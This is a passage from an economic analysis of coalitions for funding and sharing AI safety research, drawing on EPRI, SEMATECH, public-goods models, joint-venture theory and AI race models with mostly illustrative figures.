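Earlier experiments of this kind used small groups, and the good results do not seem to carry over to larger ones. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) varied the group size and found that institutions almost never formed successfully once groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. One possible reason is that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as groups grow. If people insist that everybody takes part and each person agrees 70% of the time (an illustrative guess, not a figure from the experiment), four people all agree in 24% of cases, eight in 6% and twelve in 1%. There are only a few frontier developers,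 but adding the interested states could easily bring the total above twelve. The participants were individuals, though, and organisations that negotiate for months may do better than strangers in an experiment.

### The American utilities' shared laboratory

American electricity companies set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and funded it jointly. This large voluntary coalition held together for two decades before the industry became competitive.

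The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began under pressure from Congress, which was considering a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. Power companies offered to run and fund their own institute instead, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, which draws on 1997 interviews with EPRI's managers. Members paid dues under a fixed formula based on company size, and every member could use all the results. By 1984, 473 members that delivered about 70% of the country's power were paying $303 million a year, the EPRI Journal (1985) reported. At its peak, the membership represented about 90% of generating capacity.

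EPRI may have lasted so long, contrary to the simplest reading of the theory, because regulation had largely removed the reason to free-ride. Most utilities were then regional monopolies, and regulators let them recover research spending from their customers. In the ten-developer example, suppose customers pay 80% of the cost of each unit. The developer's own cost falls to 0.2, less than the 0.3 it gets back, so every developer does the research whatever the others do.

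Regulation began to give way to competition with the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the money soon fell. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, has the figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members' contributions to EPRI, 1994 and 1996 | $424 million | $300 million |
| Companies that left EPRI between those years | – | 12 of the 80 that GAO contacted |
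| Change in all research spending by utilities, 1993 to 1996 | – | down about 33% |
| Change in spending by state research programmes, 1993 to 1996 | $83 million | $58 million |

Most of the 80 companies stayed but paid less. If the twelve that left had been paying average dues, their exit would explain about half of the fall in total payments, and the rest would come from the remaining members cutting their payments by around 17%.

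GAO found that many utilities moved money from long-term joint projects to private work with a quick return. EPRI replaced its common programme with a menu of projects, and companies no longer saw the results of projects they had not funded. Only about 10% of the companies kept supporting all or most of the programme. Managers recognised that long-term and risky work would lose funding under this system, so EPRI reserved about 12% of its budget for it. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that private spending on basic research across the electricity and gas industry fell by two-thirds between 1995 and 1996, while spending on development rose.

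Free-riding accounts for some of the drop in contributions. GAO noted that some utilities and independent power producers contributed nothing, and that research managers thought the system unfair for that reason. But membership had always been voluntary, and in 1984 companies that supplied about 30% of the country's power were not members. Free-riding alone therefore cannot explain why contributions dropped when they did.

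Cost-cutting explains more of the fall in shared research than free-riding does. Research managers told GAO that they were reducing budgets mainly to prepare for competition, and they cut research in general, not just the shared part. Contributions to EPRI fell by nearly 30%, close to the 33% fall in all utility research. If companies had mainly been free-riding, shared research should have fallen much faster than the total. The comparison is rough because the periods differ by a year and the total probably includes the payments to EPRI.

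Competition also gave companies a new reason to hold back. The National Academies observed that companies had largely lost their common interest in solving shared problems, because an improvement might now be worth more to a competitor. This differs from free-riding because the company would rather the research not happen than have its rival benefit. Companies may not have missed some of the lost work. In the 1980s, only about 10% of results in some areas came into wide use within three to five years. Making companies choose which research they paid for largely ended complaints about this low uptake.

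However, free-riding and competition reinforced each other. A monopoly utility that paid for research lost no business to a neighbour that did not pay. Once utilities competed for customers, one that paid had higher costs and could lose business. AI developers already compete, and no regulator lets them pass the cost of safety research on to captive customers, so EPRI after 1992 is the closer comparison for them.

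EPRI survived. Its revenue in 2024 was $503 million, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filing. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1995, so that is about $250 million in 1995 dollars, well below what members alone paid in 1994.

Some managers and officials proposed making contributions compulsory through a small charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid. Issues in Science and Technology argued for a legal duty on every energy company to invest in basic research, with each company free to choose where. A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 0.5% of the average price, would have raised about $1 billion a year. The gas industry already funded its own research institute through a similar levy on gas moving through interstate pipelines. But pipeline companies could reduce their payments if competition had forced them to discount their rates, so this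 funding became less certain as competition grew.

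## Which members a coalition cannot do without

The treaty models add up everyone's research, so a unit of work from one developer counts the same as a unit from any other. Some safety work combines this way. For other work, the absence of one particular party can undo everything the rest have done, or make no difference.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three rules for how much of a public good separate efforts produce. The amount can depend on the total effort, only the smallest effort, or only the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. Total effort counts if the strength of the city's wall depends on the combined work of all the builders. The smallest effort counts if attackers will climb over the wall at its lowest point. The largest effort counts if the city has several walls and only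 the highest matters.

### Who does the work under each rule

Suppose that developer A, which has a lot to lose, would do 10 units of safety work if it were the only developer, and B would do 4. Each unit costs the same as the last but adds less safety. Varian's model then gives these results when both decide at the same time:

| What counts | A does | B does | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
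| The sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The best effort | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The weakest effort | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first two rows, A sets the level because it cares most. B would have stopped at 4, and A has already gone past that, so B free-rides completely. In the third row, B sets the level even though it cares least, because A has no reason to do more than B.

The 4 in the last row is only the best of many equilibria. If both developers do 2, or both do nothing, neither gains by doing more alone. Varian shows that they reach 4 if one moves first and the other sees what it did, so an early public commitment helps in this case. When the result depends on the sum of their work, such a commitment can backfire, because A might commit to doing nothing and leave the work to B.

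Free-riding is hardest when the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, because a party that shirks also gets less. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that when participants moved in turn, they free-rode least under this weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. But weakest-link goods become more vulnerable as membership grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party that cannot or will not do much. If each party independently has a 10% chance of being one, the chance of having at least one is 41% in a group of five and 88% in a group of twenty.

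### Which rule fits which safety work

A method that needs to be found and published only once comes closest to a best-effort good. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-run effects of AI, applied Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to AI. It put technical alignment work in the same class as asteroid defence, which one country may well provide for its own benefit. The comparison covered only the technical problem, in a world where governments lead AI development and are not racing.

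Alignment research may not be purely a best-effort good, for two reasons. First, more teams have a better chance of finding a method that works. If five independent teams each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Second, every developer still has to use the method once it is found. If one developer finds it and four others ignore it, it protects only the first developer's models, and it may not work on the others' models even if they do use it.

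Security against theft looks like a weakest-link good, since a thief can target the worst-guarded copy. Barrett classifies securing nuclear materials the same way. But a developer's security matters here only if its model is worth stealing. If one company is far ahead, a thief gains little from poor security at the fifth-best developer, but if five developers have nearly equal models, the security of all five matters.

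The flaws that different members find in testing mostly add up, minus any overlap. If two teams each independently find 60 of a model's 100 flaws, together they find about 84. Incident records add up in a similar way, except when a pattern is visible only in the complete set.

Barrett's other two classes, coordination and mutual restraint, fit common standards and agreements to slow down better than they fit research. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of a review de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, also treats the number of actors whose effort matters as an important difference between AI problems. It concludes that no single type of solution suits them all.

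### Five developers, one of them outside

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If four form a coalition whose research cuts each member's risk to 0.5%, the total risk falls to 3.9%. If the fifth joins too, it falls to 2.5%.

The outsider now accounts for about half of the remaining risk, as much as the four members combined. Even if the members cut their own risk to zero, the total would still be 2%.

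The developers' risk reductions roughly add up, so the coalition's success depends much less on any one member than it would in a weakest-link problem. Each developer's cut removes about 1.4 or 1.5 percentage points of risk, whoever makes it. Four of the five developers can therefore remove 5.7 of the 7.1 points that all five could remove together. If the fifth became more reckless in response, it would have to raise its own risk to 7.8%, nearly four times the original level, to cancel out the others' cuts.

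All this assumes independence, meaning that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. Developers that train models in similar ways may share a flaw, and then their risks overlap. At the extreme, a safer developer has a catastrophe only in years when every riskier one has one too:

| | All five at 2% | Four cut to 0.5% | All five cut to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
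| Independent risks | 9.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Completely overlapping risks | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |

In the second row, the four members achieve nothing until the fifth joins. The same row applies to a thief who makes one attempt a year, always on the worst-guarded developer. Adding the fifth member is worth about 1.5 points in both rows, but the overlap changes the value of the work the other four do without it.

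### When one member or a few will pay

The economist Mancur Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. The political scientist Duncan Snidal used the term k-group for the smallest set of members that gains by providing the good even if nobody else helps. A privileged group is the case where k, the size of that set, is one.

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points for everyone (these figures are also invented). A state that would lose $3 trillion in the catastrophe gains $3 billion a year from the programme, so it should pay for it whatever others do. A state that would lose a tenth as much gains only $300 million and shouldn't pay for the programme alone. Three such states together gain $900 million, which is still less than the cost, but four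 gain $1.2 billion and form a k-group.

A k-group still has to agree to act, and it may be hard to say who belongs to it. In the earlier example, research was worthwhile only if at least four of the ten identical developers took part, and there are 210 ways to choose those four. Each developer would prefer to be one of the six who free-ride. When one or two parties are much larger than the rest, everybody knows who has to take part.

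Developers have less reason than large states to pay alone for research on catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, however much harm it does, so the programme above would be worth at most $1 billion a year to it, barely enough to break even. It has more reason to fund alignment research that also makes a product more reliable, because customers pay for reliability.

Among states, the United States and China are the obvious candidates for indispensable members. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might contribute by setting and enforcing safety standards that mainly serve its own interests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that losing control of a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, and that the United States should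 pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. If they are right, the United States has a reason to fund some of this research without waiting for others. But a government is unlikely to act on that reason unless it believes the risk is real, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it.

Political scientists have had a similar debate about free trade. In the early 1970s, hegemonic stability theory held that free trade was a public good and that it needed a dominant state to supply it reliably, as in a privileged group. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* recounts how critics later challenged both claims. The k-group suggests that a few medium-sized states can replace the dominant state if they can agree.

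### What unequal size does to stability

In the earlier model with a choice of effort, no coalition of more than three identical parties was stable. Now let parties differ in size. A party of size *a* gains *a* from each unit of total research Q, and larger parties can do proportionally more work at the same unit cost, so that its payoff is

aQ − q²/(2a)

An outsider does a² units. In a coalition whose members' sizes add up to A, a member does aA units. If it leaves, it saves a(A² − a²)/2 in costs and loses 2a²(A − a) in benefits. Staying is at least as good when

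a ≥ A/3

A member stays only if it makes up at least a third of the coalition. Three equal members just meet this threshold. If three members differ in size, the smallest falls below a third and leaves, so inequality reduces the maximum size of a stable coalition from three members to two.

Payments between members reverse this. Suppose two members each make up 45% of the coalition's size and five make up 2% each. The two large members gain almost twice as much if everyone stays as the five small ones would gain by leaving, so the large members can pay the small ones to stay, and all seven remain in the coalition.

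Singer and Musacchio allowed such payments in their model of satellite clean-up, where the benefits were nearly linear, as they are here. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions among their twelve nations, 1,280 were stable. The best one consisted of the three nations with the most satellite launches, which together had about 64% of all launches, and the three with the fewest, which together had under 2%.

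It seems odd that the mid-sized parties stayed out. In the linear version above, the member that is most expensive to keep makes up about 15% of the coalition's size. It is small enough that its exit doesn't reduce the total by much, but large enough to save a lot by leaving. A coalition of the four largest launchers would fail this test, even with payments.

Inequality helps most when the party that wants the research and the party that can do it cheaply are different. Suppose two parties each value a unit of research at 3 and can produce it for 4. Neither acts alone, but together they gain 2 from each unit. Now suppose one values it at 5 but needs 6 to produce it, while the other values it at 1 and can produce it for 2. Again neither acts alone, but if the first pays the second to do the research, together they gain 4 from each unit. A state that has money and fears accidents could be in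 roughly this position with a developer that has the models and the staff.

A coalition offers less benefit when the party that wants the research most can also do it at the lowest cost, because that party may go ahead alone and the others can free-ride. When the result depends on the weakest effort, inequality among members is harmful unless the stronger members pay to raise the level of the weaker ones.

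### Leaders, everyone or the middle powers

A small coalition may be enough because few parties can build frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and scarce chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models in a joint project, with access to chips as the reason to join. He thinks this project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state.

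Belfield's proposals assume that research inside the project depends on the best single effort or the sum of all efforts, so a few well-equipped members are enough. For security, which depends on the weakest member, they assume that there are few members. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals are much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let others reach the frontier with less computing power. China would also start outside the project, so the coalition would have at least one large outsider until it reached the agreements with adversaries that he foresees.

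Those who want broad membership worry that an outsider will catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next closest party did. It therefore proposes extending the agreement to all countries. This argument concerns a halt to dangerous AI development, which one party can spoil for everyone, and it is much weaker for a published test that works just as well if forty countries never contributed to it. Even this proposal puts only the United States and China on the initial governing council, partly because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent.

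A second argument for broad membership concerns fairness and competence. Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety requires broad cooperation and worry about leaving decisions to the few countries that build frontier systems. They also point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules began locally or nationally and became international later, so a coalition could start small and still end up broad. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes capacity building in its definition of coordinated governance, alongside evaluation, verification and incident response. Capacity building makes most sense if safety depends on the weakest member's effort, because a strong member then protects itself by helping a weak one.

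Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers work together on research, testing and incident monitoring. These are mostly sum goods, with some chance of a best-effort discovery, so middle powers can start without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Like the four smaller states in the $1 billion example, they could gain from doing so even though the two great powers would benefit without contributing.

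A coalition of middle powers that leaves out the United States and China has no frontier models of its own to study. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an ambitious joint safety project, along the lines of the physics laboratory CERN or the fusion experiment ITER, would need a lot of computing power, engineers, leading experts, and access to models through agreements with the developers. Middle powers can in principle buy the computing power and hire the engineers and experts, but they depend on companies mostly in the two excluded countries for access to models.

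The middle powers depend on the same companies to use the results. Suppose they publish a technique that halves the risk at any developer that adopts it. If none of the five developers adopts it, the total risk stays at 9.6%, however good the research was. If three do, the risk falls to 6.8%, and if all five do, it falls to 4.9%.

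## Sharing research with a competitor

The five developers in that example compete for the same customers, and the treaty models leave out this competition. A country loses little when its neighbours copy its method for cutting pollution, but a company that gives away a good technique may lose sales to a rival that adopts it. Economists study this problem through research joint ventures, in which companies share the costs or results of research while still competing in the market.

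### When cooperating rivals do more research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers production costs. If firm 1 does x₁ units of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost is

A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the unit cost without research and β is the spillover as a fraction of the rival's research, between 0 and 1. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2.

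Firm 1's research lowers firm 2's costs, but it also lowers firm 1's own costs, which makes firm 1 a stronger competitor. With a straight-line demand curve, a firm's output rises twice as much from a cut in its own unit cost as it falls from an equal cut in its rival's. If firm 2's unit cost falls by a fraction β of the reduction in firm 1's, the net effect on firm 2 is therefore proportional to 2β − 1, which is positive only if β is above one half.

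Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect. If they choose it together to maximise their combined profit, they take it into account. When the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, each firm's research is

Separately: (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Together: (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second formula is the first with 1 + β in place of 2 − β, and the two are equal when β is one half. With invented values of 100 for a − A, 1 for b and 2 for γ, the results are:

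| Spillover | Research by each firm, chosen separately | Research by each firm, chosen together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |

At a spillover of 0.2, cooperation cuts research by 40%. Each firm had been doing research partly to take business from the other, and the agreement lets both stop competing this way. Their profits still rise, so companies may willingly sign a research agreement that reduces research.

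Even the higher figure at 0.8 is below the best amount for the firms and their customers combined. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also warned that their model ignores many crucial aspects of research. In a short correction under the same title (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), they noted that spillovers are larger from early, general research than from work on a specific product, and larger between members of an agreement than from members to outsiders. By this reasoning, general work on alignment is probably a better candidate for joint research than the final adjustments to a product.

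An agreement between rivals to share all their results raises the spillover, but it can leave both with smaller cost reductions if each still decides on its own how much research to do. If the two firms with a spillover of 0.2 make such an agreement, each cuts its research from 26.3 units to 14.3, because the other gets all the benefit of its work. Each firm's unit cost then falls by only 28.6, compared with 31.6 before the agreement. If they share everything and also choose their research together, each does 40 units and unit costs fall by 80.

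Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that a joint venture that shares results without coordinating research leads to less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research. A venture that also coordinates research brings the largest combined benefit to firms and customers if the firms compete by choosing quantities, and usually also if they compete on price. For AI developers, this suggests that a promise to share all test results could reduce testing unless the members also agree on how much testing each will do.

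Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that splitting a single joint venture into two competing ones sometimes lowers prices for customers. The earlier example with two groups of four developers also favoured two groups over one, but there the reason was that each member was indispensable to its own group.

### Open or exclusive membership

Whether an open door produces a larger coalition depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose that ten identical firms sell the same product, and that each partner in a joint venture takes 1 off a member's unit cost while outsiders learn nothing. In a market where the price starts 100 above the cost of a firm working alone and falls by 1 for each unit sold, profits per firm are:

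| Joint ventures | Profit per firm |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| One of eight firms, one of two | 117 in the larger, 23 in the smaller |
| One of all ten firms | 98 |

The eight would rather keep the other two out, because two more partners would lower their costs only a little further but would turn two weak competitors into strong ones. In *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, Bloch (1995) studied firms that form such groups one after another, each only if all its members agree. With this kind of competition, the first group to form includes about three quarters of the industry.

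If the eight had to admit anyone who asked, both outsiders would join. The first would raise its profit from 23 to 111 by joining. That would leave the second with a profit of 6.5, which it could raise to 98 by joining too. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) finds more generally that, when savings grow with the size of the venture, an industry-wide joint venture is stable if membership is open, but typically not if members can restrict it. Payments between firms do not remove the members' reason to keep rivals' costs high.

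The answer reverses when most of the benefit spills over to outsiders. In the earlier model, each member of a coalition of k does k units of research and everyone benefits from the total. If three of four parties form a coalition, each member gets 5.5 and the outsider, which does less work, gets 9.5. A member that leaves to work alone still gets 5.5. Under open membership, it can instead join the outsider, so the four parties become two pairs. It then gets 6, and total research falls from 10 to 8. If the outsider can refuse, it will, because its payoff would drop from 9.5 to 6, and the coalition of three survives.

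In *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (working paper, 1998; final version with Hyukseung Shin, 2000), Yi found that when spillovers are high, exclusive membership supports more concentrated groupings than open membership, and so leads to more research. A coalition of the whole industry would be best, but it is rarely stable under either rule because of free-riding. Yi therefore suggests that governments subsidise consortia for basic research.

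Open membership therefore suits a pool of confidential security information better than a project that publishes its tests. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) models firms that decide whether to join a venture, how much information to share and how much research to do. In this model, more leakage can make the venture either larger or smaller, depending on the balance between the effects of coordination, information sharing and competition.

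### When the product is safety

An AI developer may lose when a rival's model causes a serious accident, whereas a chipmaker usually gains when a rival's production line fails. After an accident, governments may restrict all AI developers and customers may distrust all of their products. In the worst case, the accident harms everybody, including the developer's own staff and offices. The joint venture models do not include this reason to share research.

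Suppose, with invented figures, that developer A has a method that would cut developer B's yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If such an accident would cost A $3 billion, giving B the method is worth $30 million a year to A. But if the method also makes B's product more reliable and so reduces A's profit by $50 million a year, A will not share it. If A can instead share a limited version that cuts the chance by 0.8 points and reduces A's profit by only $10 million a year, A gains $14 million a year by sharing it.

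The result also depends on whom people blame. If customers saw an accident as B's own fault and moved to A, the accident might barely harm A, or might even benefit it. Developers therefore have more reason to help one another prevent accidents that the public would blame on AI in general.

Rivals have shared safety technology for similar reasons before. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

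AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the product. Bucknall and colleagues give two examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. It makes models safer, but it also improves their performance.
- Evaluators use special instructions to find out how much a model can do at its best, since a test that misses a dangerous ability is of little use. One such instruction, to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and the standing instructions of some reasoning models now include it.

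A developer that shared either technique would have helped its rivals build better products. Sharing them might still have been right, but companies therefore can't simply agree to exchange "safety research" as a category. They have to consider each technique separately, and each company knows more than the others about the commercial value of its own techniques.

### Sharing and the speed of a race

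Faster product development could also be dangerous in itself. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this problem in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends it. In the model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

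How much safety the winner gives up depends on the size of its lead and on how bad the teams think it would be to lose, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity. An enmity of 0.5 means that a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the runner-up then learns enough from the leader to halve the gap, the chance rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams that know their positions in the race can run a higher risk of disaster than teams that don't.

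Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies each reason for racing separately. Gan models three developers through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of exposure to risk at each level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

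Gan then works out when a developer would accept one more month of delay.

1. Let V be the danger that a month's delay by the whole industry would remove. Gan measures it as a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff, so a V of 1% means a fall of 0.01. (When cumulative hazard is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe.) With N developers, each one's own delay removes only V/N.
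2. Arriving a month earlier brings a developer's profits forward, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It also improves the developer's odds of winning the prize of commercial leadership. If κ is the strength of the link between early arrival and winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the two gains come to r + κ(N − 1)π/N.
3. A developer stops slowing down when the danger removed equals what it gives up. Multiplying both sides by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

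The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay has to exceed. In Gan's main case, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half, so the threshold is about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The other 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three developers, the threshold would be only the discount rate, 0.25%, because nobody gains a lead when all of them slow down together.

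| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The first row consists of inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% on research. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for less of the gap between racing and coordination. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the developers settle on 50%.

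Gan's most surprising result is that developers would slow to the coordinated pace, without any agreement about speed, if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also add to the danger and shorten the wait in the same proportion, so the developer would give the two the same relative weight as under a common rule.

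Gan's result seems to contradict the older model, in which helping the runner-up makes the winner less careful. In the older model, a team can still win by cutting safety after the gap has narrowed, whereas continuous publication in Gan's model makes a lead impossible. Real publication would probably fall between the two. Gan notes that publication delays and private research each restore part of the contest, and that foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also counts only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out criminals who could use what the developers publish. Each developer would still have a reason to hold back its best finding while reading everyone else's.

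In the model, sharing safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but developers respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. Coalition members who didn't repeat one another's work would learn more from each month of safety research. Suppose they learned 25% more. If developers kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But a month's delay now removes less danger, so racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain.

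So about two thirds to three quarters of the benefit remains, which is a good reason to share. The exact fraction comes from the same illustrative scenario, and Gan assumes that developers' safety spending stays fixed. If shared results led them to spend less, they would lose more of the benefit.

With two racing developers instead of three, the hurdle falls to 5%, capability research falls to 11% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. This suggests that two of the three developers could slow the race by merging their frontier projects. But Gan keeps each developer's computing power fixed when the number of developers changes, and a merged project would presumably have more. Gan also notes, citing work by Fudenberg and Koh, that developers that can hide their progress are harder to slow down.

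### What geopolitical rivals could share

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, where the danger of helping a competitor is greater because the competitor may be a military one. Bucknall and colleagues looked at four risks of joint safety research between such states. It could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival's capabilities more than one's own, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged four areas of research against these risks:

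| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

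Protocols are the best kind of research to share with a competitor because they mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for instance, reveals no technique. The main drawback is political, since states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Verification means checking a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Checking is unlikely to improve the system, and the parties can agree in advance what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare such an agreement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another photograph their territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a rival that helped design a checking tool could build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the tool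 in public and paying people to find its flaws would reduce the second risk.

Evaluations are more sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological or cyber attack contains expert knowledge about such attacks, though tests for false or biased answers mostly do not. The techniques that bring out a model's best performance can also improve the model. The fourth area, infrastructure, includes shared computing clusters and research software. A partner could tamper with a cluster or use it to build something harmful. General testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, carries much less risk.

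These ratings are the judgements of Bucknall and colleagues, who did not measure the risks or compare the benefits. Comparing the benefits matters because the safest things to share may also be the least useful. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little new research, and the four areas do not include methods for aligning models, where a breakthrough might be most valuable.

### American chipmakers and SEMATECH

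Fourteen American chipmakers had to work out what they could safely share when they set up SEMATECH in 1987. Japanese competitors were taking market share from them, and the US Department of Defense agreed to pay about $100 million a year, roughly as much as the members paid. The companies originally planned to develop manufacturing processes together and pass them on to every member.

SEMATECH's members found it difficult to share process knowledge. A company that got more working chips out of each silicon wafer had an advantage over the other members and did not want to reveal its methods. The members also made different kinds of chips, so they needed different processes. Within a few years, SEMATECH had moved most of its effort to working with the companies that supplied chipmaking machines and materials. It paid suppliers to improve their machines, tested the results and worked on common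 specifications. All the members bought such machines, so they could benefit from the improvements without revealing their own processes.

This made the work easier to share but less valuable to some members. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed soon after. The main complaints were that SEMATECH had turned away from the process research it had promised and that the remaining work did not justify the dues. But most members stayed, and the consortium continued after federal funding ended in the mid-1990s.

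AI developers also have suppliers, and could jointly pay for better security software, testing tools or outside evaluators without showing one another how they train their models. SEMATECH's experience suggests that such work is a realistic starting point for rivals, but that members who join hoping to get one another's alignment techniques may leave if they get only better tools.

SEMATECH's effect on research is harder to establish. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested whether the consortium raised members' total research spending, by committing them to research they would otherwise have left to others, or lowered it, mainly by saving them from repeating one another's work. They compared members with other American chipmakers and estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' research spending by about $300 million a year, which fits the second explanation.

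The estimate has important limits. The members chose to join and were generally larger and older than the companies that stayed out, so their spending might have diverged from the outsiders' even without SEMATECH. The outsiders are an imperfect comparison group because they could buy many of the improved machines. Spending is also a poor measure of how much the members learned. They may have got the same results for less money, or they may have done less research, as cooperating firms do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are low.

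If developers saved $300 million a year by not repeating one another's tests and spent it on speeding up capability research, they would lose some of the safety they had gained, much as in Gan's model. A coalition could ask members to spend the savings on safety research instead, but it would need to see their budgets to check that they had.

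## Keeping benefits for members and penalising outsiders

Companies that left SEMATECH could still buy many of the machines that its members had paid to improve. Members have less reason to leave a coalition that can keep some benefits for them or penalise outsiders in other ways.

### Clubs and linked agreements

The economist James Buchanan published a theory of clubs in 1965. Members who share a club good have to decide how many others to admit, because each newcomer pays part of the cost but also adds to the crowding. Suppose a testing centre costs $100 million a year, split equally, and each member adds $1 million to every member's costs through queues, leaks and slower decisions. Each member's total cost would be $25 million with five members, $20 million with ten and $25 million again with twenty, so the members would stop at ten.

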